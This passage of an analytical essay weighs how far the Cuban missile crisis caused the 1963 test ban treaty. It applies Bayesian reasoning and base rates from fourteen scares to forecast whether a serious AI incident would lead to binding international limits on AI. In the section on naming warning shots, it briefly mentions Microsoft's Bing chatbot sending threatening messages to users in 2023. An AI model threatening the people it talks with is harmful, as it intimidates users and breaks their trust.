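A month later Khrushchev moved about halfway, offering a partial ban tied to a five-year moratorium on underground tests. He thought agreement "impossible" without the moratorium, because the Americans would go on improving their weapons underground and the Soviet Union would have to keep testing in the atmosphere. He had a practical reason to worry, because the Soviet Union had hardly begun testing underground.

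Kennedy rejected the condition on 8 October. The two leaders agreed about which tests a partial treaty should ban but still disagreed about whether it needed the condition. They took another nine months to settle that.

### Fallout, China and West Germany

Public alarm about fallout goes back to 1954, when an American test a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing the same year. *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space*, an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes how non-nuclear states came to support the idea through the 1950s while the nuclear powers showed little enthusiasm. The Americans and the Soviets exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone.

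Concern about fallout and the difficulty of verification each explain fairly well which tests the treaty banned. The parties banned the tests that spread radioactive debris around the world and allowed underground tests, which mostly did not and were also hard to detect from abroad. Leaders whose main concern was another Cuban missile crisis might have been expected to start with missiles near borders or with surprise attack. But fallout is a poor explanation of the treaty's date, because people had already been worried about it for nine years.

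Concern about China fits the treaty's timing better. Kennedy and his advisers thought a Chinese bomb would be a serious threat and hoped that a treaty would isolate Beijing or pressure it to stop developing one. W. Averell Harriman, who led the American team in Moscow in July 1963, believed that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate the Chinese. That same month, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in talks with the Soviets and attacking their policies on a range of issues. Wang (2020), a student thesis, reports that scholars generally think Kennedy pursued the treaty partly to widen the Sino-Soviet split, but disputes this view.

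Even if the Soviet quarrel with China led Khrushchev to sign the treaty, the Cuban missile crisis may still have contributed. Chinese leaders had condemned his withdrawal of the missiles, which made the quarrel worse. If the quarrel then made a deal with Washington more attractive to him, the crisis contributed to the treaty in a way that did not depend on fear of nuclear war.

Soviet leaders feared West German nuclear weapons and an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that the European allies would help to run. A treaty that made it harder for new countries to build bombs would clearly have appealed to them with or without a crisis. Burr and Montford quote the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, telling the Soviet ambassador in August 1962, before the crisis, that their countries had a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

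But Khrushchev's letter of 28 September also discusses Berlin at length. He told Kennedy that he had put the German problem "on ice" until after the American elections in November, and meant to reopen it then. The moratorium on testing had collapsed during the previous Berlin crisis. Without the Cuban crisis, there might have been a confrontation over Berlin that winter, so it is a mistake to compare the real 1963 with an imaginary one in which nothing went wrong.

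### What changed after October 1962

The first evidence that the crisis led to the treaty is what the leaders wrote. On 19 December Khrushchev told Kennedy that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible to "solve a far simpler question", nuclear testing, and offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. An editor's note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes Khrushchev as saying that the way to prevent a thermonuclear catastrophe was to settle all issues "through negotiations and mutual concessions". Khrushchev and Brezhnev wrote in their New Year greeting, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962), that the world now expected energetic work on problems that might cause new crises. Burr and Montford also conclude that the dangers of the October crisis increased both sides' interest in a test ban.

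It's hard to know how much we can infer from these letters. Khrushchev had written just as eagerly in September, when he promised not to keep Kennedy waiting. After a public retreat, he also had good reason to present himself as a peacemaker, whatever he thought. The offer of inspections was also less new than it looked. Kennedy recalled in his reply that Moscow had mentioned two or three earlier, and Burr and Montford give three as the usual Soviet figure until late 1961, when Moscow withdrew it.

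The offer soon ran into trouble anyway. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four inspections a year, but Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes little progress from then until Khrushchev accepted an April 1963 proposal for high-level talks in Moscow. That April, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were still arguing for tests in every environment, so the crisis had not changed their minds. Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that the inspection system was a way of bringing in spies.

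Burr and Montford find that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963, more than half a year after the Cuban missile crisis. His foreign minister signed the limited ban that August. This delay is the fact hardest to reconcile with the usual story that the crisis frightened Khrushchev into accepting the treaty.

In their account, a secret correspondence between Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev, followed by Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June, broke the deadlock. The correspondence included a joint letter in April that proposed sending senior representatives to Moscow. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the State Department wanted the American and British ambassadors to hand the letter to Khrushchev personally within three days. In the speech, Kennedy called for reducing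 Cold War tensions and making a fresh effort on the test ban. Khrushchev called the speech the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt".

Kennedy's speech about peace with the Soviet Union is probably the strongest link between the crisis and the treaty. He seems unlikely to have spoken in quite that way if he had not come so close to fighting the Soviets. But when he explained in March why a test ban mattered, he named the danger of nuclear weapons spreading to fifteen or twenty-five countries, which had worried him before October.

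Some writers credit both the crisis and the preparation. *Crises as Catalysts*, an essay on the history website Not Even Past, argues that crises can open the way to arms control. It also traces the treaty to earlier work by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose staff had helped design a limited ban that needed no on-site inspections. In this account, the agency's proposals were ready when the crisis opened a "window of opportunity". Duck of Minerva's essay similarly describes the crisis as making the treaty "possible, even necessary", after years of pressure from outside the two blocs.

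Weil's undergraduate thesis, *Back from the Brink* (2011), compares theories in which Khrushchev learned from experience with rival explanations such as the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and domestic politics. Several of these factors were changing in the same few months, so it is hard to tell whether the quarrel with China, for example, would have led to the treaty without the crisis.

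### Could the crisis have delayed agreement?

The Cuban missile crisis was the third superpower crisis to interrupt the test-ban talks. The U-2 affair of 1960 ended the best chance of a treaty under Eisenhower, and the testing moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Someone who had studied only those two cases would have expected the missile crisis to hurt the talks too.

The crisis may have delayed the treaty. Kennedy had expected the negotiators to resume on 12 November 1962, and the treaty came seven months after his January target. Relief in late October may have made Kennedy and Khrushchev too ambitious. They had been discussing a partial ban only weeks before the crisis, but their letters of December and January concern a ban on all tests, which involved difficult questions about inspectors. They may have spent the winter pursuing a treaty they could not get.

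The target was optimistic, however, given the dispute about underground tests, and nobody can say with much confidence that they would have met it. Even if the crisis delayed the treaty by a few months, it could still have helped in the end by later making Khrushchev willing to drop his condition.

### Putting the doubt into numbers

The historians' argument is about two probabilities. Let q be the probability that the treaty would have come by late 1963 without any crisis, and let c be the probability that a crisis produces a treaty that would not otherwise have come. The two hypotheses are that crises can produce such treaties and that they make no difference.

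If crises make no difference, the probability of the treaty is simply q. If they matter, there are two ways to get one. It comes anyway, with probability q, or it would not have come and the crisis produces it, with probability (1 − q) × c. So the likelihood ratio is

(q + (1 − q) × c) ÷ q

With q and c both at 50%, 100 repetitions of the autumn of 1962 would produce 50 treaties if crises made no difference. If crises mattered, the same 50 repetitions would lead to a treaty, and so would half of the other 50, for a total of 75. The ratio is 75 to 50, or 1.5.

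The table starts from a 30% probability that crises matter. In the last column, crises that matter never fail, so c is 100%.

| q, chance of a treaty anyway | Likelihood ratio, c = 50% | 30% becomes | 30% becomes, if c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 70% | 81% |
| 30% | 2.2 | 48% | 59% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 39% | 46% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 33% | 35% |

The value of q matters far more than the value of c. Even if c is 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ q, which is 1.25 if the treaty had an 80% chance anyway. With a ratio that low, the 1963 treaty could not show that crises are powerful, however powerful anyone thinks they are.

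Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude starting point for q. The Geneva talks opened at the end of October 1958 and had produced no treaty four years later, so the rule puts the chance of one in the fifth year at 1 in 6, or 17%. That ignores everything in the letters. By October 1962 the two leaders agreed about three environments, neither wanted inspectors for those, and both had reasons to worry about new nuclear powers. These facts should raise the estimate a good deal, though the dispute over underground tests and the likelihood of more trouble in Berlin should limit the increase. An estimate of 10% is too low given the draft of August 1962, and 80% is too high given that Moscow rejected it. Something between 30% and 50% seems defensible, which, with c at 50%, would raise the 30% prior to between 39% and 48%.

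The value of q also depends on the deadline, because a longer period would have given the negotiators more chances. It would be higher for a treaty by the end of 1965 than for one by the end of 1963. Someone who thinks the crisis only brought the treaty forward by two years can therefore use the 1963 deadline and find strong evidence that crises matter, or use the 1965 deadline and find almost none.

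The formula also leaves out the possibility that a crisis wrecks a treaty. Let d be the chance that a crisis stops one that would otherwise have come in time. The ratio becomes

(q × (1 − d) + (1 − q) × c) ÷ q

With d at 20%, c at 50% and q at 50%, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.3, and the 30% prior rises only to 36%. If q is 80% instead, the ratio is 0.925 and the treaty would be slight evidence against the hypothesis, because crises of this kind would prevent more treaties than they caused.

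### A reader torn between historians

All of this assumes a settled value of q, which most readers don't have. They have read one historian who thinks the treaty was nearly ready and another who thinks it was hopeless without the crisis, and found both fairly persuasive.

Bayes's rule in its usual form applies when we are certain of the evidence. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended it to uncertain evidence, and his method is now called Jeffrey conditionalization. His standard example was a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose the light leaves a shopkeeper 70% confident that the cloth is green and 30% that it is blue. Green cloth sells within a day 40% of the time and blue cloth 80% of the time. The shopkeeper should weight each rate by the probability of that colour, so the probability of a sale within a day is 0.7 × 40% plus 0.3 × 80%, or 52%.

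In general, for a hypothesis H and an uncertain claim A,

new P(H) = P(H, given A) × new P(A) + P(H, given not-A) × new P(not-A)

Here H is "crises matter" and A is "the treaty was nearly ready". Suppose the first historian's account implies a q of 80%, the second's implies a q of 10%, and one of them is right. According to the table, the reader would put H at 33% on the first account and 70% on the second. A reader who thinks each account is equally likely to be right should put H at about 51%. A reader who gives the first account an 80% chance of being right should put H at 40%.

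Reading the historians may change how probable each account is, but the method works only if it doesn't change what the reader would conclude about crises from knowing that a particular account was true. If the second historian's book also has a chapter on other crises that led to treaties, that chapter is a different kind of evidence, and the reader needs to account for it separately.

The weights must also reflect all the evidence, including the fact that the treaty was signed. Suppose someone reads only documents from before the crisis and gives each account 50%. The signing was much more likely if the treaty had been nearly ready, so it is evidence for the first historian's account. With the numbers above, the weights should shift to 78% and 22%, and the final probability that crises matter is 41% rather than 51%. Present-day readers who are evenly divided because they studied the state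 of the talks in 1962 have probably not made this adjustment.

### Effects on the conditional forecast and on the uplift

The conditional forecast can rest on a count of how often limits followed scares, whether or not the scares caused them. The forecaster who started at 10%, and gave that estimate the weight of ten cases, moved to 18% after counting 1963 as a success in this way.

How much a forecaster expects a scare to raise the chance of binding limits depends almost entirely on whether they think the missile crisis caused the test ban. Two forecasters might both give limits an 18% chance after the next scare. One thinks the crisis produced the treaty and gives limits only a 3% chance without a scare, so by that estimate a scare adds 15 percentage points. The other thinks patient negotiation produced it and gives limits a 16% chance without a scare, so a scare adds only 2 points.

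The chance of a treaty after a crisis and the crisis's contribution to that chance can move in opposite directions. Suppose crises do matter, with c at 50%. If q was 10%, the chance of the 1963 treaty after the crisis was 55%, and the crisis accounted for 45 points of it. If q was 80%, the chance was 90%, and the crisis accounted for only 10 points. So if the treaty was closer to ready, one could have predicted it more confidently in November 1962, but the crisis had less to do with it.

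The forecast of binding limits given an AI incident avoids the question of whether the crisis caused the treaty only if the incident happens in conditions similar to those around the test ban. If limits had almost no chance without an incident, nearly all of the forecast probability would come from the incident's effect, and the doubt about whether the crisis caused the treaty would again apply in full.

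If the 1963 test ban came mainly from earlier drafts and years of talks, it is mostly evidence about incidents that happen when a draft treaty is ready. A forecaster could keep two estimates of the chance that an incident leads to binding limits, one for when a draft is ready and one for when it isn't. Both start at 10%, and the test ban raises only the first, to 18%. If there is a 25% chance that a draft will be ready when a serious AI incident happens, the overall forecast is 12%, so the precedent has raised it by 2 points instead of 8. Whether AI has any groundwork of this sort is a separate question.

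Someone who thinks the treaty needed both the crisis and the preparation would reach the same two estimates but a different uplift. On this view, an incident might make a great difference if a draft is ready and very little if not. Anyone who holds this view and wants binding limits has good reason to start drafting before an incident.

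## Choosing the class of comparable events

One treaty after one crisis gives no base rate, so a forecaster has to look at what governments did after other scares. The forecaster must decide which events were enough like the Cuban missile crisis to count. That crisis was a confrontation between nuclear powers, a near miss, and a shock to public opinion. Limits may have followed nuclear confrontations more often than they followed near misses in general.

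### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster treats as comparable, and the base rate is the share of them that had the outcome in question. Most events belong to many classes. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Records for women of 60, for smokers and for marathon runners will give three different answers, and hardly anyone belongs to all three groups.

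The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice helps little with a famous crisis. The narrowest class containing the Cuban missile crisis is the crisis itself, which gives a base rate of 100% for binding limits, and any larger class includes events that resemble it less.

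Philosophers often treated this as a problem only for people who define probability as Reichenbach did. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that other accounts face versions of it, including some that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. His partial remedy was to make every probability conditional, so that limits have one chance given a nuclear crisis and another given an industrial accident, and there is no need for a single chance that ignores the class. But he conceded that a forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

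*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A forecast of how governments will respond to the next serious AI incident is an individual case.

### Why count at all?

People forecast badly when they ignore base rates. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) distinguished an inside view, which builds a forecast from the plans and details of the case at hand, from an outside view, which starts with the record of similar cases. They argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and so take the inside view, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

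*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes at length the example of a team that set out in Israel in 1976 to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. After about a year, the members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Daniel Kahneman then asked an expert on the team how similar groups had fared. About 40% had given up, and all the groups the expert could remember finishing had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on regardless and finished about eight years later.

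Kahneman admits in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey was informal and below scientific standards, but it was still far more accurate than the team's own guesses. Someone who reasons from the fear of October 1962 to the treaty of August 1963, and then to AI, is taking an inside view of a vivid story and could use a similar correction from comparable cases.

The expert was comparing teams that all did much the same job, whereas scares have much less in common. Some forecasters trust the outside view only when they have a dozen or so cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. No list of scares comes close to that standard for AI.

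When the resemblance is this loose, people can choose whichever class gives the answer they want, which critics call "reference class tennis". Someone who expects limits on AI can cite the Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl and the ozone hole, all of which led to treaties, while a skeptic can cite Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Fukushima and the West African Ebola epidemic, none of which led to a treaty within five years. The obvious remedy is to put all these events in one table and score them by the same rules.

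### Fourteen scares

The table scores fourteen events by a strict rule and a loose one. Under the strict rule, an event succeeds if the states concerned agreed within three years to a binding limit on what they may build, test, deploy or produce. Under the loose rule, any binding agreement within five years is enough. Both rules also require that serious accounts give the event some of the credit for the agreement. The steps follow the earlier scale, where 0 means nothing binding, 1 a link, 2 a duty to notify or assist, and 3 a limit.

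| Class | Event | Binding result within five years | Highest step | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Cuba, 1962 | Hotline and test ban, 1963 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | Middle East alert, 1973 | None credited to the alert | 0 | No | No |
| Nuclear | Able Archer, 1983 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Nuclear | Brasstacks, 1986–87 | Pact against attacking nuclear sites, 1988 | 2 | No | Yes |
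| Nuclear | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | None credited to the launch | 0 | No | No |
| Nuclear | Kargil, 1999 | None | 0 | No | No |
| Accident | Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | 0 | No | No |
| Accident | Bhopal, 1984 | None | 0 | No | No |
| Accident | Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Accident | Fukushima, 2011 | None | 0 | No | No |
| Slow harm | Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
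| Slow harm | SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations, 2005 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Slow harm | Ebola, 2014 | None | 0 | No | No |
| Slow harm | COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations, 2024 | 2 | No | Yes |

These are the base rates:

| Class | Events | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crises and false alarms | 6 | 1 (17%) | 3 (50%) |
| Technological accidents | 4 | 0 (0%) | 1 (25%) |
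| Slow or diffuse harms | 4 | 1 (25%) | 3 (75%) |
| All | 14 | 2 (14%) | 7 (50%) |

Anyone who writes such rules today already knows how the cases turned out, so the cut-offs deserve some suspicion. A limit of two years instead of three would have excluded the Montreal Protocol and halved the strict rate.

With so few events, the true rates could be very different from the observed ones. Laplace's method, applied to all fourteen events under the strict rule, gives an estimate of 19%, with a 95% range of 4% to 40%. Even for accidents, none of which passed, the method leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 45%.

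The table can also supply the prior that leaves out 1963. Starting from Laplace's uniform distribution and adding the thirteen other events gives 13% under the strict rule and 47% under the loose one. Adding Cuba raises these to 19% and 50%, increases of about five and three points, while the choice of rule changes the estimate by more than thirty. Cuba matters most to someone who considers only nuclear crises and counts only limits, raising their estimate from 14% to 25%, because it is the only success among the six.

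### Nuclear crises and false alarms

On 24 October 1973, during an Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its forces on a higher alert because Moscow had threatened to send troops to Egypt. A little over eight months later, on 3 July 1974, the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The gap between the Cuban crisis and the 1963 treaty was about a month longer. Hardly anyone thinks the alert produced the 1974 treaty, so the table lists the alert as a failure. But a reader who knew only the dates would think the 1973 alert was as good a precedent as the 1962 crisis.

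Treaties followed crises partly because Washington and Moscow signed treaties so often. After the 1963 ban, the two governments signed further nuclear limits in 1967, 1968, 1971, 1972, 1974, 1976, 1979, 1987, 1991, 1993 and 1996. This list includes multilateral treaties and some that never took effect. For a randomly chosen day between the signing of the 1963 treaty and the end of 1995, the chance that a new limit followed within a year is about 32%, and the chance that one followed within five years is 89%.

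These figures are a rough estimate of q, the chance of a treaty without a crisis. Since the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ q, a limit signed within five years of a US-Soviet crisis has a ratio of at most 1.12, which is almost no evidence that the crisis mattered. For a limit signed within a year, as in 1963, the maximum is about 3. This comparison may understate the effect of the Cuban missile crisis, though. Before 1963 the two governments had agreed on only one comparable limit, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions there. If the missile crisis started the habit of signing such treaties, it also made them more likely to follow the ordinary days after it, and these figures would overstate q.

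Able Archer was a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some aircraft on alert, and historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. Some think the episode made President Ronald Reagan more willing to negotiate. But less than two weeks after it ended, the Soviet delegation walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles, and the two sides did not sign a treaty banning the land-based missiles until December 1987.

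Arms control scholars account for that treaty without relying on Able Archer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes it to new inspection procedures that exposed fewer military secrets. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* emphasises political changes in both countries, which left each government less sure that the other would cheat. The table's "yes" under the loose rule is therefore generous.

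Brasstacks was a huge Indian military exercise that nearly led to war with Pakistan in early 1987. In December 1988 the two countries promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every year. The promise does not restrict what either country may build, test or deploy, so the agreement is on step 2 in the table. Counting it as a limit would double the strict rate for nuclear events, from one in six to two in six. The two leaders had already agreed to the idea orally in December 1985, so, as with the test ban, it predated the crisis.

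In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, although Norway had announced the launch in advance. Russia signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the following year, but negotiations on it had begun before the launch and were unrelated to it. In June 2000, just over five years after the false alarm, the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre for sharing warnings of missile launches. This was a more direct response to the incident, but the centre never opened.

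India and Pakistan fought the Kargil war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The war produced no binding agreement within five years. In 2005 the two countries agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but by then they had been through another long military standoff.

### Accidents, the ozone hole and epidemics

In March 1979, a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. It released little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators tightened their rules, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments studied the accident but did not seek a treaty. From 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sent safety review teams to countries that asked for them.

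In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and no binding agreement on such plants followed within five years. In 1993 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents, but few states joined it.

People cite the Chernobyl accident as proof that disasters produce treaties. Swedish workers detected its fallout two days after the explosion of 26 April 1986, before Moscow had admitted anything. By the end of September, states had adopted two conventions. The first requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The second sets up a procedure for requesting help, but lets the country asked say it can't provide any.

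The Chernobyl conventions do not limit reactors. They ban no design and require no plant to close, and the last working reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which followed in 1994, states are to upgrade unsafe plants or plan to shut them down, but they may consider their energy needs when choosing the date. After Fukushima, where a tsunami led to three meltdowns in 2011, the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan.

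The ozone hole is the only event outside the nuclear class that led to a limit. British scientists reported in May 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals responsible, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Chemists had already described the danger in 1974, and governments had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985.

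Epidemics have mostly led to duties to report. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the legally binding International Health Regulations to require states to report any event that might become an international emergency. A coder who counted only new treaties would score SARS as a failure. Ebola led to criticism of the WHO's late response but to no new obligations. After COVID-19, members amended the regulations in 2024 and adopted a separate pandemic agreement in 2025, which took more than three years to negotiate and does not include the United States.

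### Five conditions for agreement

A study in a newsletter on AI and geopolitics compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, with shorter accounts of SARS and Ebola, to find out when warning shots lead to international agreements. It identified five conditions that made agreement more likely:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to convene states and draft a treaty
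- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a technical or policy solution that states can adopt quickly

The study uses the political scientist John Kingdon's argument that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. After Chernobyl, the cause was clear, the fallout had reached many countries, and the IAEA, which the Soviet Union had already joined, had lawyers and engineers who could draft a convention. At Three Mile Island, the harm stayed in Pennsylvania and American regulators could fix the problem themselves. A world health body existed before COVID-19, but the origin of the virus was in dispute and relations between the United States and China were poor.

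The account of the ozone treaty is the most persuasive. By 1987 the United Nations Environment Programme had already held years of negotiations. DuPont, an American chemical company and a powerful opponent of regulation, had developed profitable substitutes for the harmful chemicals, which gave it a reason to support regulation. A treaty process was therefore already under way when the scare came, much as one was when the missile crisis began.

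The conditions describe these cases well, but it is hard to know how well they would predict the next one. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the study has only about six events. Some conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards. For example, few people in 1981 would have said that the politics favoured a strong environmental treaty under the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation. The study describes its findings as a rough map and notes that the conditions overlap.

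The fourteen events in the table allow a crude check of the last condition. Negotiators were already discussing a limit in five of them: Cuba, the 1973 alert, Able Archer, the Norwegian rocket and the ozone hole. Two of those five pass the strict rule, and none of the other nine do. This fits the suggestion that a scare helps when a draft is ready. But the suggestion came from Cuba, so Cuba can't be an independent test of it. Without Cuba, one of the remaining four passes, compared with none of the other nine.

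### Evidence from larger samples

Larger samples exist, although they measure somewhat different things. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested the common belief that disasters bring reform. Governments in 85 countries had scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5 under a United Nations framework for reducing disaster risk. The researchers compared the change in each country's scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of disasters it had suffered in the earlier period and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses, all relative to what was normal for that country.

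Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters tended to report slightly less improvement, but there was almost no relationship overall. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, although its economic losses in those years were 3.4 times its long-term average. Chile, whose losses were about 5.5 times its average, reported the second-largest improvement of any country, so a researcher who studied only Chile would have concluded that disasters lead to reform.

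About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, whether or not they had been hit hard. Unlike the story of 1963, the study includes cases without a major disaster, so it helps show how much a disaster raises the chance of reform. Its relevance to treaties is limited because the scores come from governments assessing their own national policies, and because a bad flood season is much more ordinary than a nuclear standoff. The study should modestly lower a forecaster's confidence that scares in general cause reform.

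The best evidence on agreements between rivals concerns how rarely they limit arms at all. Coe and Vaynman ask why, since arms races are expensive and two rivals could in principle agree on the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the rarity, because a state could let inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, including weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

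In their model, one state might arm and the other wants to check that it doesn't. There are two thresholds. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and attack or build up its own forces. If spies and satellites can meet the first threshold, no inspections are necessary. Otherwise a deal is possible only if

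monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ monitoring the inspected state can safely allow

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its explanation on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had already given up its banned weapons when it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces, which might have revealed how to kill Saddam Hussein. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

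The design has an advantage over most arguments from precedent because it includes both successes and failures, but it doesn't show how many attempts at arms control failed. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, a little more than the number of wars between states. That is about two every three years, but the total covers the whole world and includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated. If ten pairs of rivals could have reached an agreement in any given year, an invented but reasonable number, each pair's chance would have been about 7% a year.

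In the model, a crisis can convince both governments that conflict would be more costly than they had thought. That makes any workable deal more valuable to them, but it does not make inspections less revealing. This suggests choosing the reference class by how states could check compliance rather than by the type of danger. The 1963 ban belongs with the battleship treaties because each government could police it from outside, so its success is weak evidence about limits that need inspectors.

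### Selection on the outcome

People usually find precedents by starting with a treaty and looking for the event before it. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars had concluded that controlling labour helped growth because fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil all suppressed or controlled their trade unions. Geddes scored labour repression in a much larger set of developing countries. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the larger sample, where slow-growing countries had repressed their unions just as often, it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative.

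Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats set off revolutions in societies with a certain structure. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with roughly that structure and checked whether they had a revolution within twenty years of losing a war and either being invaded or losing territory. Revolution followed only one of eight such defeats, in Bolivia. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any recent defeat.

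People chose the Cuban precedent for its outcome too, and a sample of Cuba, Chernobyl and the ozone hole can't show how often scares lead to treaties, because each was picked for the treaty that followed. The fourteen events are a better sample, since half of them fail even the loose rule, but they are all famous, some partly because of what came next. Five less-cited nuclear scares are the Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969, the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 and the Indian-Pakistani standoff of 2001–02. None passes the strict rule, so adding them would reduce the rate for nuclear events from one in six to one in eleven, or 9%.

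The date an analyst stops counting can also decide the result. Geddes cites Albert Hirschman, who ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when prices had briefly steadied. He suggested that countries eventually learn to control inflation, but it soon returned. Someone who scored COVID-19 in May 2024 would have recorded a failure under both rules, but governments amended the health regulations on 1 June.

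### Naming the event afterwards

Responding to the threatening messages that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent to users in 2023, the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people can take it as evidence of danger or as evidence that the safeguards work. If people call a near miss a warning shot only when it changes minds, it is true by definition that warning shots change minds.

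Counting only the events people remember as warning shots can greatly inflate the base rate. Suppose there are twenty equally alarming events and governments respond to four of them with limits. If people remember those four and only two of the other sixteen, they will count four successes in six, or 67%, when the true rate is 20%.

Defining a warning shot as an event that makes a larger danger believable leaves the difficulty in place, because the definition still depends on how people react. It is usable only if the analyst judges belief separately from policy, using evidence such as evacuations, military alerts and opinion polls from the first few weeks. By that standard, Three Mile Island was a warning shot that led to no treaty. The Norwegian rocket is harder to classify, since many people heard of it only later and some were reassured that nobody had fired.

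### Crises that leave no record

All six nuclear events in the table ended without nuclear war. If one had led to a full-scale war between the superpowers, there might be nobody left to compare precedents, and there would certainly be no test ban to discuss. The record therefore contains only crises that people survived, so the absence of nuclear war in it is weak evidence that the crises were safe.

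Suppose ten worlds each went through a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. In three, the crisis ended in nuclear war, and two of the other seven adopted binding limits. Historians comparing the surviving worlds would find that limits followed two crises in seven, or 29%. At the start of such a crisis, the chance of limits would be only two in ten, or 20%. A forecaster estimating the probability of limits after a warning shot should use the 29%, since a warning shot by definition stops short of global catastrophe. Someone who hopes for a frightening crisis because it might bring limits should use the 20% and weigh it against the 30% chance of nuclear war.

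## How much of a nuclear crisis carries over to an AI incident

The forecaster who moved from 10% to 18% after counting the test ban gave it the same weight as a case involving AI, which assumes that an AI incident would be just like the missile crisis. Someone who thinks the two are only partly alike needs a way to give the treaty partial weight. Medical researchers face the same problem when an old trial resembles a new one, and they have a standard method for giving the old trial's data less weight.

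### Borrowing from an earlier trial

Suppose doctors are testing a treatment on children and can't recruit enough of them. Results from earlier patients would help, but those patients were not quite the same. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* simulates such a trial with the earlier results given full weight, half weight and no weight.

Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed the general method, called the power prior. They raise the probability of the old data under each hypothesis to a power w between 0 and 1, which is the discount weight. At w = 1 the old data count as much as new data would, and at w = 0 they don't count at all. At w = 1/2, one success favours a 90% rate of limits over a 10% rate by three to one, the square root of the nine to one it would give at full weight.

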